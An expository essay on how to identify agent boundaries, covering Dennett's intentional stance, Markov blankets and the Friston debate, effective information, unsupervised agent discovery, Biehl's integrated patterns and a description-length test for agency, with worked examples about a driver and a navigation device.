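# How to Decide Which Parts of a System Form a Single Agent

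## What it means to draw an agent's boundary

An agent, in the loosest sense, is a system that acts to achieve a goal. People, cats and bacteria are common examples, and many writers add firms, countries and some computer programs. The *agent boundary* separates the parts of a system that belong to an agent from everything else. A cat's skin seems an obvious boundary, but there is no equally obvious place to draw one for a brain, a committee or a set of interacting programs. Philosophers, biologists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to find the boundary from how a system works or behaves, but they do not share a definition of an agent, and no method is generally accepted.

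A woman is driving to an airport with a navigation device on the dashboard. She chose the destination. The device holds the map, computes the route and displays each turn, and the car carries her there. Which of these parts make up the agent?

When a driver follows a navigation device to the airport, one might count her alone as the agent, since she could get out, take a train and still be on her way there. Another motorist at a junction treats the driver and car as one thing, because he has to predict where the car will go. Someone who wants to predict the whole route does better to include the device too, if the driver doesn't know the area and follows its directions. *Decomposing Agency*, an essay on agents whose functions lie in separate systems, lists four features that an agent needs: goals, the capacity to act, awareness of the situation, and the capacity to plan. A person making tea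 has all four in one body. On the drive to the airport, the driver has the goal, the car provides most of the capacity to act, and the device does the planning. The essay gives Google Maps as one example of planning capacity that comes from outside.

The skin doesn't settle where the boundary lies for people either. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare someone who rotates a shape in the head, someone who rotates it on a screen with a button, and someone who does it with a neural implant. They argue that if the implant counts as part of the person's thinking, being outside the skull is not enough to exclude the button. But then it is hard to say how far the boundary extends. An essay in The Philosophers' Magazine points out that a person who finds the airport with a phone also relies on a cellular network, satellites and a database of maps. Excluding the satellites because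 they transmit the same signals whoever is driving would also exclude the map stored in the phone, which is the same for every driver too. *Decomposing Agency* raises a similar question about money, and leaves it open, by suggesting that if she pays a taxi driver instead, the boundary might include him too.

### Three questions and four kinds of evidence

Disputes of this sort mix three questions, which are whether a part is an agent at all, where it ends, and whether several parts make one agent or many. Answering one does not settle the others. A driver is clearly an agent, but her limits are open to argument. A thermostat has a visible casing, but it is doubtful that it is an agent. If a passenger with a paper map replaces the navigation device, both people are agents with clear edges, but it is unclear whether the pair forms a further agent. In *Where Should Complexity Go?*, Bryson suggests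 that software modules that need extensive real-time coordination should probably count as elements of a single agent. Applied to people, that rule would count a driver and a map-reader who exchange a word at each junction as two agents.

People have tried four criteria for deciding which parts of a system form an agent. The first is separation from the surroundings, but a rock is well separated from its surroundings, and so is a soap bubble, which Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, gives as an example of an entity that is not an agent. The second is behaviour that a goal explains, but a ball at the bottom of a bowl also behaves just as it would if it wanted to be there. The third is the concentration of planning and prediction in a few parts, but a navigation device does nearly all the route planning and has no destination until somebody enters one. The fourth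 is the shortest adequate description of the system's behaviour. That description depends on what one chose to record and on the language one used, and a very short description may contain no agent at all, as with the orbit of a planet.

Some accounts therefore require several of these at once. *Agent*, a web page on the structure of agents, requires a boundary, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and a mechanism that uses the model and the values to choose actions. It argues that the world model is necessary because a fixed sequence of actions that improves matters in one environment may make them worse in another, so a system that succeeds across many environments must use information about which one it is in. According to the page, the boundary may be fuzzy.

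### Dennett's stances

The best-known account of treating something as an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he described three strategies, which he called stances, for predicting a chess-playing computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, one assumes that each part works as designed and traces through the program to find the move. From the *intentional stance*, one assumes that the machine has certain goals and information, and works out which move would be most rational given both. A malfunction can make predictions from the design stance wrong, and poor design alone can make predictions from the intentional stance wrong. Even so, Dennett thought the intentional stance was the only manageable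 way for an opponent to predict the best chess computers of the day.

The physical and design stances yield, roughly, a *mechanism model* of a part, which is a rule from inputs to outputs that does not involve a goal. The intentional stance yields an *agent model*, which uses a goal and a way of pursuing it to derive the part's outputs.

Goals are too easy to attribute. Dennett (1981) raises this problem himself in *True Believers*, using the example of a lectern. If we credit the lectern with believing that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there, then it does what a rational agent would do by staying still. Dennett replies that this story adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit.

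He contrasts this with a case in which a listener overhears a woman's half of a telephone conversation and predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle of wine. A Martian physicist with unlimited computing power could predict the same from the motions of particles, but he would have to compute even details such as the braking at a distant intersection that averts a collision, while the listener needs only a few sentences of talk. Dennett holds that we are free to choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that its success or failure is an objective fact.

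The listener never had to say where the agent ends, though, because the prediction is the same whether the agent is the caller alone or the caller together with the car. The stance applies to a system that somebody has already picked out, so it helps decide whether something is an agent much more than where that agent ends. Dennett compares predictions, whereas Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, check for consistency. They ask whether a machine's internal states can be read as beliefs that change as probability theory requires, and its outputs as the best actions given those beliefs and a goal. They start with a machine that has definite inputs, internal states and outputs, and explicitly treat obtaining such a machine from a wider universe as a separate problem. A *candidate part* is a set of components that someone has proposed as a single agent but not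 yet tested.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, refuse to leave the picking-out to an observer. They set three conditions.

The first requirement, which they call individuality, is that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A table, a pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it convenient to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer, also an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell avoids this regress because its own chemistry builds and repairs its membrane.

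An agent must also be the source of its activity, which Barandiaran and colleagues call interactional asymmetry. They try and reject two ways of measuring this. Energy use fails because a gliding bird uses almost none and still directs its flight. Statistical influence has trouble distinguishing a person who dives off a cliff from one who falls, since both are bodies under gravity for nearly the whole descent. They settle for a weaker criterion, in which system and environment affect each other under certain conditions and the agent is the side that sometimes changes some of those conditions. In symbols, Δp = H(S) over a limited stretch of time, where S is the agent's state and p stands for the conditions it can affect. The diver makes such a change by jumping, which takes them from solid ground into free fall.

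The remaining condition is normativity, which means that the activity must be able to succeed or fail by a standard that belongs to the system itself. Planets cannot fail to obey the laws of physics, but a bacterium can fail to reach its food, and a cell that stops doing certain things falls apart. Barandiaran (2025) later summarized this contrast in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, writing that in agents, norms take the place of laws and goals take the place of equilibria.

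Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Source of activity | Own norm | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | yes | no | yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | no |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bacterium swimming towards food by means of its metabolism | yes | yes | yes | yes |

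The middle three rows show that an individual must meet both of the other conditions to be an agent, since each case meets only one. No row tests individuality in this way. Barandiaran and colleagues treat it as a precondition, because activity and norms must belong to an individual. By their account, the driver on the way to the airport would clearly be an agent, but the car and the device would not, because designers and users decided what counts as part of each and what each is for.

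The drawback of this firmness is that the conditions require yes-or-no judgements about how a system organises itself and give no quantity to compute from a record of its behaviour. Barandiaran and colleagues would not see this as a fault, because they regard evidence from behaviour alone as weaker than a study of the mechanism. Still, the conditions are hard to turn into mathematics. Biehl takes from them the idea that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, but his thesis offers formal definitions only of entities, action and perception, and leaves goals out. The regress argument is also less damaging to accounts that rely on an observer than it seems, because an observer can propose a boundary and still be wrong about it, provided that some measurement can decide between competing proposals.

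### Bits, codes and interventions

The measurements that follow come from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty and communication. A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the driver is equally likely to take any of four exits from a roundabout, two such questions identify her choice, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. *Entropy* extends this measure to outcomes with unequal probabilities. It is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each outcome and the sum is over all outcomes. If she takes the exits with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits.

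A *code* assigns a string of 0s and 1s to each outcome so that a reader can recover the outcomes without ambiguity. If the four exits get the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111, the average length is 1.75 bits per roundabout, which equals the entropy. No unambiguous code has a shorter average length. In general, an outcome of probability p should get a string of about −log₂ p bits, so a model that assigned high probability to what then happened also provides a short code for it. We can therefore make Dennett's comparison of predictions by comparing code lengths.

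Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, considers a picture of 900 black and white dots. Sending it dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the dots form regular bars with a few errors, one can instead send the rule for the bars and a list of the errors. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone can find it. The *description length* is the number of bits needed to state a model and then the data given that model. Suppose the rule takes 100 bits and locating each wrong dot takes 10 bits. With 9 wrong dots, the total is 190 bits. With 225 wrong dots, a quarter of the picture, the list alone takes 2,250 bits. The pattern is still real, because a code that uses few bits for the common correct dots and more for the wrong ones reduces the total to about 830. When half the dots are wrong, no code brings the total below 900 bits.

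The limit of this search is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the data, which is the length of the shortest program that prints the data and stops. No procedure can compute it for all data. Changing the programming language can also change it by up to a fixed amount, which matters when the descriptions being compared are short. In practice, researchers compare particular codes, and failing to find a short description doesn't prove that none exists.

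Finding boundaries also requires knowing how parts relate. *Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the display shows left and right equally often, and the driver turns as shown nine times in ten. An observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about her next turn before seeing the display and 0.47 bits afterwards, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. If the car always goes where she points the steering wheel, the display and the car also share 0.53 bits. But to someone who knows the position of the steering wheel, the display gives no further information about the car, so the display and the car are *conditionally independent* given the steering wheel. A set of variables that makes the whole inside of a part conditionally independent of the outside is called a *Markov blanket*.

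These numbers don't show whether the driver obeys the display or already knows the road and the device has learned her habits. An *intervention*, which sets a variable or a mechanism from outside to see what changes, can distinguish the two cases. When a coin toss decides what the display shows, the 0.53 bits remain if she obeys the display but fall to zero if she was taking her own route.

Goals must also be expressed as numbers, and a *utility function* does this by assigning a number to each outcome. Suppose that arriving on time is worth 10 to the driver, arriving late is worth 4 and not arriving is worth 0. The motorway gets her there on time with probability 0.7 and late otherwise, so its expected value is 8.2. The back roads get her there on time with probability 0.9 and otherwise not at all, so their expected value is 9.0 and she should take them. If arriving late were worth 8, the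 motorway would have an expected value of 9.4 and be the better choice. An observer can therefore learn something about her utility function from the route she chooses, as long as he is right about the probabilities and she does maximise expected value.

### The order of work

An analyst begins by choosing variables, since a poor choice can hide the patterns in a system. Dennett notes that one of his noisier pictures of bars would look almost random if it were rewritten as hexadecimal digits, because each digit covers four dots and the bars are ten dots wide. For the drive, an analyst might record steering angles, nerve impulses, or only the roads taken.

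Next, the analyst proposes boundaries. *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, an essay on how to detect unfamiliar agents, poses the hardest form of this problem, in which the analyst has only raw data and no known agents to start from. The analyst then tests each candidate part for agency. One way is to compare an agent model of the part with a mechanism model, using description length or the closely related Bayesian method. Another is to change the consequences of the part's actions and see whether its behaviour changes. If a part passes, the analyst looks inside it for the components that do the *planning*, meaning those that choose actions by comparing their predicted consequences. In the example of the drive to the airport, this step separates the device from the car, which a test on the whole vehicle would group together.

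It makes sense only then to decide whether driver and device, or driver and map-reader, make one agent or two. The last step is to repeat the analysis with other variables, codes and stretches of time. If the record had covered the driver's daily commute, the analysis might well have excluded the device, since she knows that road without it.

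## Choosing the level of description and proposing candidate boundaries

An analyst who records only the roads taken on a drive to the airport cannot separate the driver from the car, because a boundary can only separate variables that were recorded. But more detailed records are not always better, because details that don't affect what happens next can hide a simple regularity.

### Effective information

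In 2013, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues proposed a way to compare levels of detail. It starts from a system's *transition probabilities*, which give, for each state, the chance that each state comes next. The system is set to a random state, with every state equally likely, and the *effective information* is how much knowing that state reduces uncertainty about the next one, measured in bits. This is written EI = I(X; Y), the mutual information between the random state X and the next state Y.

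For example, a system might have four states. From state 1, 2 or 3 it moves to one of those three with equal probability, possibly the same one, and from state 4 it never moves. If all four starting states are equally likely, so are all four next states, and the entropy of the next state is 2 bits. Someone who knows the starting state still has log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the next state if the system started in state 1, 2 or 3, and none if it started in state 4. The average over the four starting states is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 ≈ 0.81 bits.

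We can merge states 1 to 3 into a single state, A, and call state 4 B. Each of these two states always leads to itself. If A and B are equally likely at the start, knowing which one the system was in removes one bit of uncertainty about its next state, so the coarser description has more effective information than the finer one. Hoel calls this increase *causal emergence*.

Other mergers do worse. For the figures below, we assume that a system in a merged state is equally likely to be in any of the states combined to form it.

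| Description | Effective information |
|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 bits |
| 1 merged with 2 | 0.92 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 1.00 bit |
| 1 merged with 4, and 2 with 3 | 0.08 bits |
| All four merged | 0 bits |

According to *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning* (2026), a working draft that builds on Hoel's measure, effective information is high when each state leaves little uncertainty about the next and different states lead to different successors. Merging states 1 to 3 removes the random movement among them. Merging all four also removes this randomness, but it leaves only one state, so effective information is zero.

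The rise from 0.81 to 1 bit comes entirely from a change in the starting probabilities. The three moving states together have a starting probability of 3/4 in the four-state description, but A, which merges them, has a starting probability of 1/2. If A kept the 3/4, the merged description would also score 0.81 bits. The merger therefore adds no predictive information. A better reason to prefer it is that it loses none while using two states instead of four.

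None of this has much to do with agency yet. State 4 keeps itself going, but a stone also persists without being an agent. A clock hand that steps through twelve positions has effective information of log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits, because each position leads to exactly one other, yet the clock has no goal. Choosing a level of description also differs from drawing a boundary, because Hoel's method groups the *states* of a whole system, while an agent boundary groups its *parts*. If the four states had described the driver and her car together, the merger would have shown which of their joint conditions were worth telling apart, but not which parts belonged to the driver.

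The 2026 draft tries to close this gap by adding a search for parts. An analyst first computes the effective information for many ways of merging states and keeps the one that scores highest. At that level, the analyst then looks for a network of subsystems that would produce the observed transition probabilities by sending one another messages. The network G to choose is the one with the lowest value of

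D(T ‖ T_G) + λ · Complexity(G),

where T stands for the observed transition probabilities and T_G for those that the network implies. D measures how poorly T_G stands in for T, and λ sets the penalty for a complicated network. This is close in spirit to description length, which also adds the cost of a model to the cost of what the model fails to predict. Clusters with strong links inside and weak links to the rest are the candidate parts.

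Besides claiming that this procedure yields candidates, the draft argues for the stronger thesis that in systems shaped by selection, agents have their boundaries at the level with the highest effective information. The argument relies on earlier work by Hallgren and on a quantity called causal power, the fraction of uncertainty about the future that a subsystem A accounts for, I(Future; A)/H(Future). According to the draft, selection favours systems that control their own futures, and a system does this best when its parts are tightly linked to each other and well separated from everything else.

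But mutual information doesn't measure control. A barometer shares information with tomorrow's weather but doesn't influence it. The draft also contains no simulation or data set in which the two kinds of analysis identify the same boundary, so for now the thesis is a conjecture. The search would also take a lot of computation. There are 15 ways to group four states and 115,975 ways to group ten, and a system of ten on-off switches has 1,024 states.

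### Markov blankets

Most proposals for finding boundaries involve identifying the variables that separate the inside of a part from the outside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in 1988, for networks in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend on it. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, explain such networks with a version of Pearl's burglar alarm example. A burglar or a neighbour's cat may cause movement in a house, either movement or a power surge may set off the alarm, and the alarm may lead a neighbour to phone.

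The blanket of the variable "movement" contains its parents (burglar and cat), its child (the alarm) and the child's other parent (the power surge). Somebody who knows all four learns nothing more about the movement from the telephone call. The surge belongs to the blanket, even though surges have nothing to do with movement, because once the alarm has gone off, learning that there was no surge makes movement more likely.

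When people use a blanket as an agent boundary, they sort all the variables into four kinds. *Internal* variables are those inside the part. *Sensory* variables carry the influence of the outside to them, and *active* variables carry their influence out. Everything else is *external*. The sensory and active variables make up the blanket, and the condition is

p(internal | blanket, external) = p(internal | blanket).

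One might count the driver's beliefs and plans as internal, the light and sound that reach her as sensory, and her hand and foot movements as active, which leaves the road, the car and the navigation device external. One could equally put the driver and the car inside together, with light passing through the windscreen as sensory and the turning of the wheels as active. Both divisions might satisfy the condition, so a blanket can at best shorten the list of candidates.

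Memory can violate the condition. Suppose the driver passed a traffic jam ten minutes ago and still remembers it. The jam is probably still there, so her memory is correlated with the state of the road behind her, even if nothing she now sees or does reveals the jam. In their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue that such cases are normal in living systems. They point out that the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time, whereas organisms and their surroundings act on each other continually, and the resulting correlations make true blankets highly unusual.

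One remedy is to apply the condition to a single step in time. Given the current values of the internal, sensory and active variables, the analyst checks whether knowing the next internal state would still help predict the next external state. The driver's present memory of the jam already accounts for her memory a moment later, so the jam no longer counts against her boundary.

Even then, a real boundary will rarely pass exactly. An *approximate blanket* therefore allows a small leak, ε:

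I(internal; external | sensory, active) ≤ ε.

The single-step version uses the internal and external variables at the next moment, and conditions on the present internal state as well as the sensory and active variables. A leak in this sense is information that bypasses the blanket, so information that travels through the sensory variables doesn't count, however much there is.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain at the airport, given everything recorded about what the driver sees and does. She has heard a radio forecast, which the analyst forgot to record, and her belief about the rain is right 60% of the time. Her belief and the weather then share 0.03 bits of information that the recorded blanket doesn't explain. The boundary passes if ε is 0.05 and fails if ε is 0.01. Recording the radio as a sensory variable would account for this shared information, so a failed test may mean that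 the analyst drew the boundary in the wrong place or only that the record is incomplete.

### Searching for blankets in unlabelled data

Checking a proposed blanket is easier than finding one. Unsupervised Agent Discovery, an algorithm by Gunnar Zarncke, looks for approximate blankets in a table of numbers that change over time, without being told which columns belong together. It has five steps:

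1. Discard the variables that show too little activity.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test whether each cluster has a blanket, up to a leak of ε.
4. If the test fails, reduce N and go back to the second step.
5. Sort the variables of each cluster into sensory, active and internal, and treat all the others as external to it.

Zarncke tried the algorithm on data from a simulation in which a chosen number of simple agents, each following a few fixed rules, shared an environment. Because he had built the agents, he could compare the clusters with the actual agents.

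Agents that interacted or shared resources soon ended up in one cluster. This happened partly because of the fourth step. With fewer, larger clusters, more of the dependence between variables falls inside clusters, where the test doesn't count it. With a single cluster, nothing lies outside and the leak is zero. The algorithm can always pass the test by merging clusters, and it will merge two agents whenever ε is too small to allow for the contact between them. With a low ε, two drivers negotiating a narrow street might come out as one agent. Zarncke accepts that the merger follows from the strict condition, since agents that interact are not independent. He thinks a useful boundary would leak somewhat and lie where an agent can still have an effective rule for turning inputs into outputs. Raising ε would keep more agents apart, but the data don't determine how far to raise it.

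The algorithm also merged things that had no contact at all. If several solar panels stand apart but respond to the sun with the same internal changes and the same outputs, the clustering step groups them and the blanket test confirms them as one agent. Zarncke found this counterintuitive at first and later sensible. His later view is defensible, because a single rule describes all the panels and the record contains no event in which they differ. But if someone shaded one panel, it would immediately behave differently from the others. A record of undisturbed behaviour can't show this. Experiments can, and they form a separate family of methods.

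The algorithm also tended to misclassify variables that hardly changed during the recording, because it needs many samples to determine what a variable depends on. Zarncke rewrote his simulated agents so that they had no rare changes of state, and he suggests that a practical version should flag variables that seldom change. Outside a simulation, an algorithm of this kind might discard important variables in its first step. The driver's destination, for example, stays the same for the whole trip but explains most of what she does. The analysis also mixes old behaviour with new if an agent learns a new way of behaving halfway through the recording.

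Hidden common causes are harder to deal with. If two motorists listen to the same traffic reports and the record leaves out the radio, their turns will be correlated with nothing in the record to explain it, and the algorithm may treat them as one agent. Longer recordings don't help if they also leave out the radio. Zarncke regards this as a serious problem for agents whose parts are spread over many places, such as a language model that runs on several computers and depends on human operators.

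The algorithm has yet to find agents in real-world data, and the computation it requires grows combinatorially with the number of variables. Zarncke responds to the computational concern by arguing that people identify agents in complicated scenes fairly well, so some efficient procedure must exist. His argument is reasonable, but people also interact with what they observe and draw on a lifetime of experience with agents, and the algorithm does neither. He also sketches measures of memory and of one agent's model of another, but these require the boundaries to be correct already.

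### Agents that move

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent occupies the same variables throughout. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, published an argument, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, that this assumption defeats the whole approach. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* presents the argument using the example of a grasshopper.

Suppose a model of a meadow has one variable for the physical contents of each small region at each moment. A grasshopper is about to jump left or right, depending on what it senses, and an analyst wants a set of variables that surrounds only the grasshopper. If the set includes the regions along both possible paths, it also contains empty air on the side the grasshopper doesn't choose. If the set includes neither path, it no longer contains the grasshopper after the jump. This problem doesn't arise for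 a stone that stays put, but it affects nearly all agents because their movements depend on what they sense.

According to Demski, an analyst can't wait to see which way the grasshopper goes before choosing its Markov blanket, because a blanket is defined by the probabilities in the model before anyone fills in what happened. If the analyst knew the value of every variable, there would be no uncertainty left for a blanket to screen off, and any set of variables would count as one. Giving the grasshopper its own variable, which refers to it wherever it is, doesn't help either, because anyone who can write down such a model has already found the grasshopper and no longer needs a blanket to find it.

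John Wentworth, who also works on the theory of agents, replied that Demski's notion of a blanket, a set of nodes that cuts a network in two, was too narrow. For Wentworth, a blanket is any random quantity that, once known, makes one group of variables independent of another. It can be a complicated function of the variables in the model, such as the temperature at the grasshopper's skin. To compute this, one searches the meadow for the grasshopper and reads off the temperature at its surface. The rule stays the same as the grasshopper moves, although the region it picks out changes. Zarncke uses a similar idea when he suggests drawing boundaries around quantities that remain unchanged as an agent moves.

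Wentworth conceded that part of the objection might still hold, because an analyst who knows which function to use seems to know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that skin temperature and the light falling on the skin form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. He withdrew the original argument, which he now says rested on an unnecessary assumption that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model of the world.

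He still sees a drawback to giving up that assumption. An agent boundary should have inputs and outputs, which are causal notions. When a blanket consists of nodes in a causal network, the arrows show which variables act on the inside and which the inside acts on. A function of thousands of variables has no such arrows. One suggestion in the same discussion was to build a simpler causal model whose variables are functions of the detailed ones, and to require that interventions in the two models match. Three other researchers told the person who wrote the grasshopper summary that they strongly disagreed with the original argument.

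Wentworth's reply seems right, but allowing functions makes the search much larger. Five on-off variables have 2³², or more than four billion, functions with an on-off value. The condition also becomes too easy to meet, because a function that copies the whole outside world would count as a blanket around anything. An analyst who allows functions therefore needs a way to favor simple ones, and the number of bits needed to state a function is an obvious measure of simplicity.

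### Models and real boundaries

Another objection is that, even if the mathematics is right, a blanket may be a feature of the model rather than of the system itself. The best-known use of blankets as boundaries comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle*. On this view, systems that maintain themselves do so by keeping their free energy low, which is roughly a measure of how badly their internal states account for what they sense. Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish *Pearl blankets*, which are tools for reasoning about a model, from *Friston blankets*, which are supposed to be boundaries in the world. They argue that writers on the free energy principle conflate the two, and that the success of Pearl blankets as a statistical tool is no evidence for Friston blankets.

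The main example in the preprint of the paper is a simulation that Friston published in 2013. Particles drift in a thick fluid and affect each other through short-range mechanical and electrochemical forces. When the simulation stops, Friston tabulates which particles affect which electrochemically. He takes the eight most densely connected particles as the internal states and identifies their blanket by finding their parents, their children and their children's other parents. Plotted in space, the blanket surrounds the eight particles much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

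Bruineberg and colleagues find the picture less impressive than it looks. Short-range forces in a dense crowd were bound to put the neighbours of the eight particles around them. Friston gave no reason for leaving the mechanical forces out of the table. He also had to decide how many particles to count as internal before he could identify a blanket. The same holds for any network, because each variable has its own blanket and starting from a different variable gives a different one. An analyst therefore can't use the blanket to work out what is inside.

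They use the knee-jerk reflex to show how much a blanket can differ from a sensible boundary. A doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can each activate the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the brain's command is the internal variable, the spinal neurons are its child and the hammer is the child's other parent, so the patient's blanket includes the hammer. Moving the boundary outwards doesn't help. If the spinal neurons are internal and the kick is active, anything else that could move the leg, such as another person's foot, joins the blanket as another parent of the kick.

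Where the blanket's boundary falls depends on how detailed the network is. A critic might call the network too crude because it leaves out the steps in which the hammer strikes a tendon, which stretches a muscle, which sends a signal to the spine. Adding those links would take the hammer out of the blanket, but it would also support Bruineberg and colleagues' argument, since the boundary would have moved when only the level of detail changed. Researchers normally choose that level by asking which is the simplest model that accounts for their data, and the data depend on the instrument. Someone with brain scans that average over large groups of neurons cannot draw a boundary between two neurons. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that users of blankets face a dilemma. They can treat blankets as modelling tools, which settle no philosophical questions, or they can add premises about what counts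 as a real boundary, and those premises then mostly determine where the boundary falls.

In *The empire strikes back*, one of thirty-five commentaries published with the paper, Ramstead (2021) denies that there are two kinds of blanket. He argues that a blanket is the same object in a static network and in a system that changes over time, just as 1 is the same number among the whole numbers, where nothing lies between it and 2, and among the real numbers, where infinitely many numbers do. He adds that the free energy principle does not require blankets to be real. A scientist can use them to model an organism's boundary and then compare that model with others by how well it accounts for the evidence.

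Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning but think the distinction is too sharp. A researcher may start with a blanket as a convenience and gradually add details about the mechanism, such as how a cell makes its own membrane. Each detail makes the model a more specific claim about the real boundary. They answer the objection that the blanket itself then contributes nothing by saying that it still specifies the part of the model that concerns the boundary.

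*Bayesian realism and structural representation*, by Kiefer and Hohwy, gives the most direct defence of realism. They argue that a good theory has a structure resembling that of what it describes, and that asserting the theory means attributing that structure to the world. A hillwalker reading a map expects to find the slopes that the contour lines represent, but not the lines themselves. Realism is also compatible with a system having many blankets, because all of them may be real and the scientist's interests only determine which one gets attention. Another commentator argued similarly that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary.

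Kiefer and Hohwy also concede that the free energy principle is interesting for its account of how systems maintain their boundaries, "however initially identified", and that we can tell organisms from their environments well enough without it. That may be true of organisms, but with a committee or a set of programs, identifying the boundary is the whole problem. The concession therefore matters more for finding agents than the dispute over realism does. Menary and Gillett (2022) similarly argue that neither Pearl blankets nor Friston blankets can settle where the mind ends.

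*The Emperor Is Naked* (2022), Bruineberg and colleagues' reply to the commentaries, returns to whether the two kinds of blanket are really one, what believing in Friston blankets commits someone to, and what such blankets explain. An analyst who wants only a list of candidate parts can ignore most of this debate. Ramstead's modest reading is enough for that, provided that some later test can reject a bad candidate. Every reading still has the problem that the candidates depend on the starting variable and the level of detail, so an analyst should try several of each.

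### Integrated patterns in space and time

To handle a moving agent, Biehl looks for *patterns* rather than a fixed set of variables or a function that follows the agent around. A pattern gives particular values to particular variables at particular times. An example is "a grasshopper in the middle of the meadow now and on the left a moment later". A pattern can start in one set of variables and finish in another.

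Biehl treats space and time together because the usual alternative breaks down when structures collide. Many methods identify structures at each moment and then match them from one moment to the next. A standard test case is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, in which a small shape called a glider travels diagonally. Matching is easy as long as gliders stay apart. When two collide and one comes out, it isn't clear whether it is the first, the second or something new. Biehl finds the same weakness in Friston's 2013 account of a living organism as a system with a blanket. In his view, Hoel's merged states don't solve the problem either, because they are still variables and not structures like gliders.

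Biehl's criterion is that every part of a pattern must make every other part more probable. The intuition comes from living things, since half a cat is much rarer than a whole one. To apply the criterion, one splits a pattern into parts and computes

log₂ [ p(whole pattern) / (p(part 1) × p(part 2) × …) ].

This value is zero if the parts are independent and positive if they occur together more often than by chance. One repeats the calculation for every way of splitting the pattern and keeps the lowest value, which Biehl calls *complete local integration*. If it is positive, the pattern counts as an entity.

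Suppose the meadow is empty half the time. Otherwise a grasshopper sits in the middle and then jumps left or right with equal probability. The pattern "middle, then left" has probability 1/4. Its two parts have probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, whose product is 1/8, so the pattern scores log₂((1/4)/(1/8)) = 1 bit. "Middle, then right" also scores 1 bit. The grasshopper counts as an entity whichever way it jumps, and nobody has to draw one boundary that covers both cases.

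The criterion also excludes things that merely happen to be nearby. If we add to the pattern a leaf that lies in a corner of the meadow half the time, whatever the grasshopper does, the larger pattern has probability 1/8. Splitting it into grasshopper and leaf gives 1/4 × 1/2, which is also 1/8, so the lowest score is zero and the combination is not an entity.

Empty air is harder to exclude. If the grasshopper jumps left, the right side of the meadow is certain to be empty, so the emptiness and the jump make each other more probable. The pattern "middle, then left, with nothing on the right" has a lowest score of 0.42 bits. This is lower than the score for the grasshopper alone, but it is positive, so the pattern also counts as an entity. Biehl's measure therefore produces overlapping candidates, some of which include empty air, and the analyst needs another rule to choose among them. Choosing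 the candidate with the highest score would work here.

The calculation is also infeasible for large systems. A pattern across ten variables can be split in more than 100,000 ways, and the number of patterns to check also grows quickly with the size of the system. Biehl's examples use systems of two variables, and he expects larger ones to need substantial approximations. An integrated pattern is only a candidate part, because even a perfect calculation would identify soap bubbles as well as bacteria.

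## Testing by description length whether a part is an agent

A search for boundaries can return a bacterium, a soap bubble and a parked car. To decide which of them are worth describing by a goal, an analyst can use code lengths. The analyst finds the shortest mechanism model and the shortest agent model of each candidate part's behaviour, adds to each model's length the bits needed to correct its wrong predictions, and compares the totals.

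Statisticians call this rule *minimum description length*. In the notation of *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026), one chooses the model θ that minimizes L(θ) + L(x | θ), where L(θ) is the length of the model and L(x | θ) is the length of the data x given the model. For an agent model, L(θ) must include the length of the goal's description.

Suppose a car passes 20 junctions with four exits each. Listing the exits takes 2 bits per junction, or 40 bits. An analyst with a map first tries the rule "go straight on, and turn right where the road ends". Picking this rule out of 256 such rules takes 8 bits, and it gets 7 exits wrong. To correct it, the analyst states the number of errors (4.4 bits, since it can be anything from 0 to 20), the junctions where they fall (16.2 bits), and which of the three other exits the car took each time (11.1 bits). The total is 39.7 bits, barely less than the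 list. The analyst then tries "the car is going to this address by the best route". Picking one address out of 1,024 takes 10 bits. The car left the best route at only 2 junctions, so the corrections take 15.1 bits and the total is 25.1 bits.

The test has to count the bits needed to state the goal, because otherwise every behaviour would pass. The goal "take exactly these 20 exits" leaves no errors, but it takes 40 bits to state, and reporting that there were no errors takes another 4.4 bits. Dennett's lectern also fails, because its supposed wish takes longer to state than "it doesn't move".

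A difference in code length is also a statement about odds. Because code lengths are negative logarithms of probabilities, Bayes' rule becomes

P(agent | data) / P(mechanism | data) = [P(agent) / P(mechanism)] × 2^(L_mechanism − L_agent),

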